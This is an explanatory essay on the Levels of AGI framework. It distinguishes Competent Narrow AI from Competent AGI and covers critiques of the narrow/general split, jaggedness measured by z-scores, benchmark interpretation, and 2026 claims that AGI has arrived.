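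Morris and colleagues suggest that the documentation for leading general models should describe how their performance level varies from task to task. The same documentation would help for narrow products. An entry for Siri could state the version, the kind of request and the people it was compared with, so that readers could check the entry.

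## How to tell Competent Narrow AI from Competent AGI

Competent Narrow AI and Competent AGI both have to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult, but on different numbers of tasks. A narrow system needs to do so on only one clearly scoped task, while an AGI must do so on most cognitive tasks. Each task is judged against people who have that particular skill, such as translators for translation and accountants for bookkeeping. Almost no individual could meet that standard across most tasks, so Competent AGI is much harder to reach than the word "competent" suggests.

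### What Competent AGI requires

The metacognitive tasks that Morris and colleagues would test include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and modelling what other people think. They consider learning essential because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. Knowing when to ask for help requires predicting how well one will do at a task and judging afterwards how well one did. A narrow system needs none of these abilities. For example, a toxicity detector can be Competent at classifying comments even if it never learns anything new or signals doubt.

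Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. They expect "a very high percentage", but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Elsewhere they write "most" tasks and "the majority" of a benchmark. A system that reached the median on 70% of tasks would have passed "most" of them, but probably not "a very high percentage". They also leave open whether any tasks are compulsory, even though they call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality.

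According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast is 2050. We can learn little about Competent AGI from this forecast, because LEAP's performance standard is closer to the Expert row of DeepMind's table, and the table has no cost condition.

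Showing that a system falls short of a general level is easier than showing that it has reached it. According to Morris and colleagues, testers can rule a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. To earn the rating, a system has to pass most of a benchmark that testers keep extending with new tasks. After enough testing, they argue, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. But they don't say how many everyday failures would disqualify a system that passes 98% of the benchmark, and if one would, allowing a score below 100% makes very little difference.

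### Language models in two cells

Morris and colleagues listed the leading language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI, and also as Competent Narrow AI for short essays and simple coding. They judged the models only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy.

The double listing is consistent, because a system's generality depends on the level of performance in question. One way to write this is:

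G(p) = the share of cognitive tasks on which a system reaches at least the pth percentile of skilled adults

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 tasks. It does at least as well as an unskilled person on 190 of them, reaches the median of skilled adults on 60, and reaches the 90th percentile on 12. G(50) is then 30% and G(90) is 6%. The model is general at Level 1 but covers only a limited set of tasks at Levels 2 and 3. It would become a Competent AGI if G(50) reached the "very high percentage" that Morris and colleagues have in mind.

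The same rule applies to the voice assistants that Amazon, Google and Apple are rebuilding around general models, but a tester must first decide whether to rate the model or the product. If a rebuilt Siri can draft letters, explain tax rules and write code as well as set timers, the product is general, and its level is the one it reaches on most tasks. It can also have a separate narrow rating for timers. If Apple blocks everything except timers, music and factual questions, the product is narrow, however capable the model inside it is.

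The principle of potential over deployment lets a tester rate an unreleased product, but a product that can't be used to write essays still doesn't earn a rating for essays. The rebuilt assistant would also have to be tested again on timers, because a general model might be slower or less dependable at them than the old assistant.

### Criticisms of the narrow-or-general split

If the invented model improved from 60 tasks at the median to 140, it would probably still be an Emerging AGI, and the table would not show that it had become broader.

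*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* uses five degrees of generality to capture such differences. They range from mastery of a single task (G.1) to mastery of a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all human cognitive domains (G.5). AlphaGo is at G.1 and a Waymo self-driving car is at G.2, but both would be narrow under Levels of AGI.

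The scale is less helpful for language models. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also use tools such as a web browser, both get G.3. Giving each model one grade is tidier than placing it in two cells, but the scale sets no percentile for "operating successfully" in a domain. A defender of the original scheme could reply that breadth means little until someone specifies the level of performance. The 2023 models could do a wide range of tasks as well as an unskilled person and a small range as well as a skilled one, and a single grade for generality can't express both. Reporting G(50) as a percentage would address the criticism without adding columns, although someone would still have to choose the tasks.

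In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) add a "Broad" column between narrow and general, for diverse and complex tasks across several domains. The column is mainly for what they call specialized generalists, systems that outperform 90% of human experts in at least one field and match an unskilled person at nearly everything else. They argue that such systems would be valuable well before AGI.

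But at Levels 1 and 2, the new column contains only the words "Intermediate state", with no examples. Language models stay in the same two cells as before, so the column doesn't resolve the case where it seems most needed. The original table can already describe a specialized generalist, as an Emerging AGI that is Expert at a named task. Zhang and colleagues add a reason to care about that combination.

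In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) defines a system as narrow if people have to change it from outside whenever new circumstances call for different behaviour, and rejects the idea that narrowness is about the range of tasks. He counts writing prompts, further training and setting up document retrieval as outside changes, and concludes that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, are mostly narrow. On this definition, a very capable system can be very narrow, and narrowness comes in degrees.

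Kriuk's standard would move the language models of 2023 out of the general column. It draws attention to the weeks of human tuning that may lie behind a high benchmark score. But counting prompts as changes to the system seems too strict. A manager who briefs a new employee also acts from outside, and we don't usually conclude that the employee has narrow abilities. Levels of AGI already covers part of Kriuk's concern by requiring a general system to learn new skills. And by his standard, a program that tunes itself to solve one family of equations could be less narrow than a chatbot that writes, translates and codes. That comparison may be useful, but it doesn't tell a buyer which tasks either system can do.

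### What people can delegate to each

Morris and colleagues tie both cells to roles on their autonomy scale, along with the risks that each role brings.

| Cell | Likely role | Possible role | Examples of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent Narrow AI | Tool, for the mundane parts of a task | Consultant, when a person calls on it | As a tool: de-skilling, disruption of established industries. As a consultant: over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
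| Competent AGI | Collaborator: the person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | None listed | People treating the AI as human, including one-sided emotional attachments; rapid social change |

With a toxicity detector, de-skilling would mean that moderators get worse at judging comments because they rarely do it unaided. Over-trust would mean that they accept the detector's classification of dialect or reclaimed slurs, where it may be less accurate than they are. The ratings show which roles are feasible, but a website can limit both risks by giving the detector a smaller role than its abilities would allow.

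A narrow system generally needs a higher level than a general one to fill the same role. Morris and colleagues think an Emerging general system is likely to be enough for a consultant, because it may be Competent or Expert at the specific task. They also list Expert Narrow AI as likely to be enough for a collaborator, and give the example of a chess-playing program that trains a player. This example fits poorly with their remark that collaboration may only work well if the AI has strong metacognitive abilities.

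Competent Narrow AI and Competent AGI are closer in risk than a reader might infer from the table. Morris and colleagues think that for all narrow AI, and for AGI below the Expert level, the dangers come more from what people do with AI than from the AI itself. These claims are predictions and are not based on experiments.

### Jaggedness

A Competent AGI could still be far better at some tasks than at others. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a system's AGI level as a floor with spikes of higher ability above it. They call this unevenness jaggedness and measure it relative to people, so a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as humans counts as smooth.

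Their method converts each test score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the model and the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. Values are capped at a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The paper works through examples for two of Google's models on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The percentiles below assume that human scores follow a bell curve.

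| Test | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.2; z = 1.99; about 98th percentile | 14.25; z = 2.29; almost 99th percentile |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%; z = −1.02; about 15th percentile | 75%; z = 0.47; about 68th percentile |

If these people were suitable samples of skilled adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be Expert at the mathematics and below Competent at the puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro would be at least Competent at both. Morris, Altman and colleagues use the figures only to illustrate the method and don't endorse either test. Still, the example shows how quickly a weakness can disappear from one model to the next.

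They also propose a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. It falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, while the average z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38. Neither figure gives an AGI level, and a tester has to look at the weakest results to find a model's floor. A model that was equally bad at everything would have an index of 0, and a model with z-scores of 3 and −1 would average 1 despite being well below the human average on one of its two tasks.

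The floor matters to users because, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues, a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable. The floor may also matter for jobs. The original Levels of AGI paper associates job displacement with Expert AGI, but Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest that AI could replace workers in particular sectors sooner if its floor were at about Competent and its spikes matched the work. They expect very jagged systems to complement workers instead, because people would still be needed where the AI is weak. Their paper doesn't test these hypotheses on employment data.

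### Whether any system has reached Competent AGI

The September 2025 table still marks Competent AGI "not yet achieved", but its ratings of language models date from 2023, and at least one is out of date. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for such work, but "Emerging" no longer describes the best models' ability at mathematics. Getting better at mathematics doesn't improve a model's performance on its weakest tasks, though, so the proof doesn't show whether a model has become a Competent AGI.

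Scores on broader tests can be mistaken for percentiles. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is a share of projects rather than a rank among professionals, so it doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5.2 is at the 41st percentile and just short of Competent.

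That would be a mistake even under generous assumptions, because the same score is compatible with reaching Level 2 on anywhere from none of the projects to about five-sixths of them. Suppose each project's human result came from a randomly chosen professional, and no two results were equally good. The score would then be the model's average percentile across the projects. The model could be at the 41st percentile on every project, and so Competent at none. It could also be exactly at the median on about 83% of them and worse than every professional on the rest, since half of 83% is about 41%. Testers would need results from several professionals on each project to narrow this range.

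The index also gives a reason to doubt the predicted roles. An agent that takes on a whole freelance project has more independence than a collaborator, and the Levels of AGI paper predicts that general systems will need at least the Expert level for that. Either people are delegating more than the paper predicted, or the best systems now perform above their rated level.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about history, not the result of a measurement. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, citing Astra's abilities. Neither man claimed that Astra had reached Level 2 for general systems, Competent AGI, a claim that would need percentiles over a wide range of tasks.

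Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and co-author of the Levels of AGI paper, disagreed with both men. He thought Astra did not meet even OpenAI's definition of AGI, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. He still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. By 25 November he had raised it to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

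Legg's minimal AGI is close to Competent AGI but probably easier to reach. The Decoder describes it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Most people can't draft a commercial lease, so a minimal AGI wouldn't have to either, whereas a Competent AGI would have to match the median skilled adult at most such specialised tasks. Legg would test for minimal AGI by running a system through the full range of typical tasks, then giving teams of people full access and months to search for weak points. This would be good for finding everyday failures, but it wouldn't produce the percentiles that Level 2 requires.
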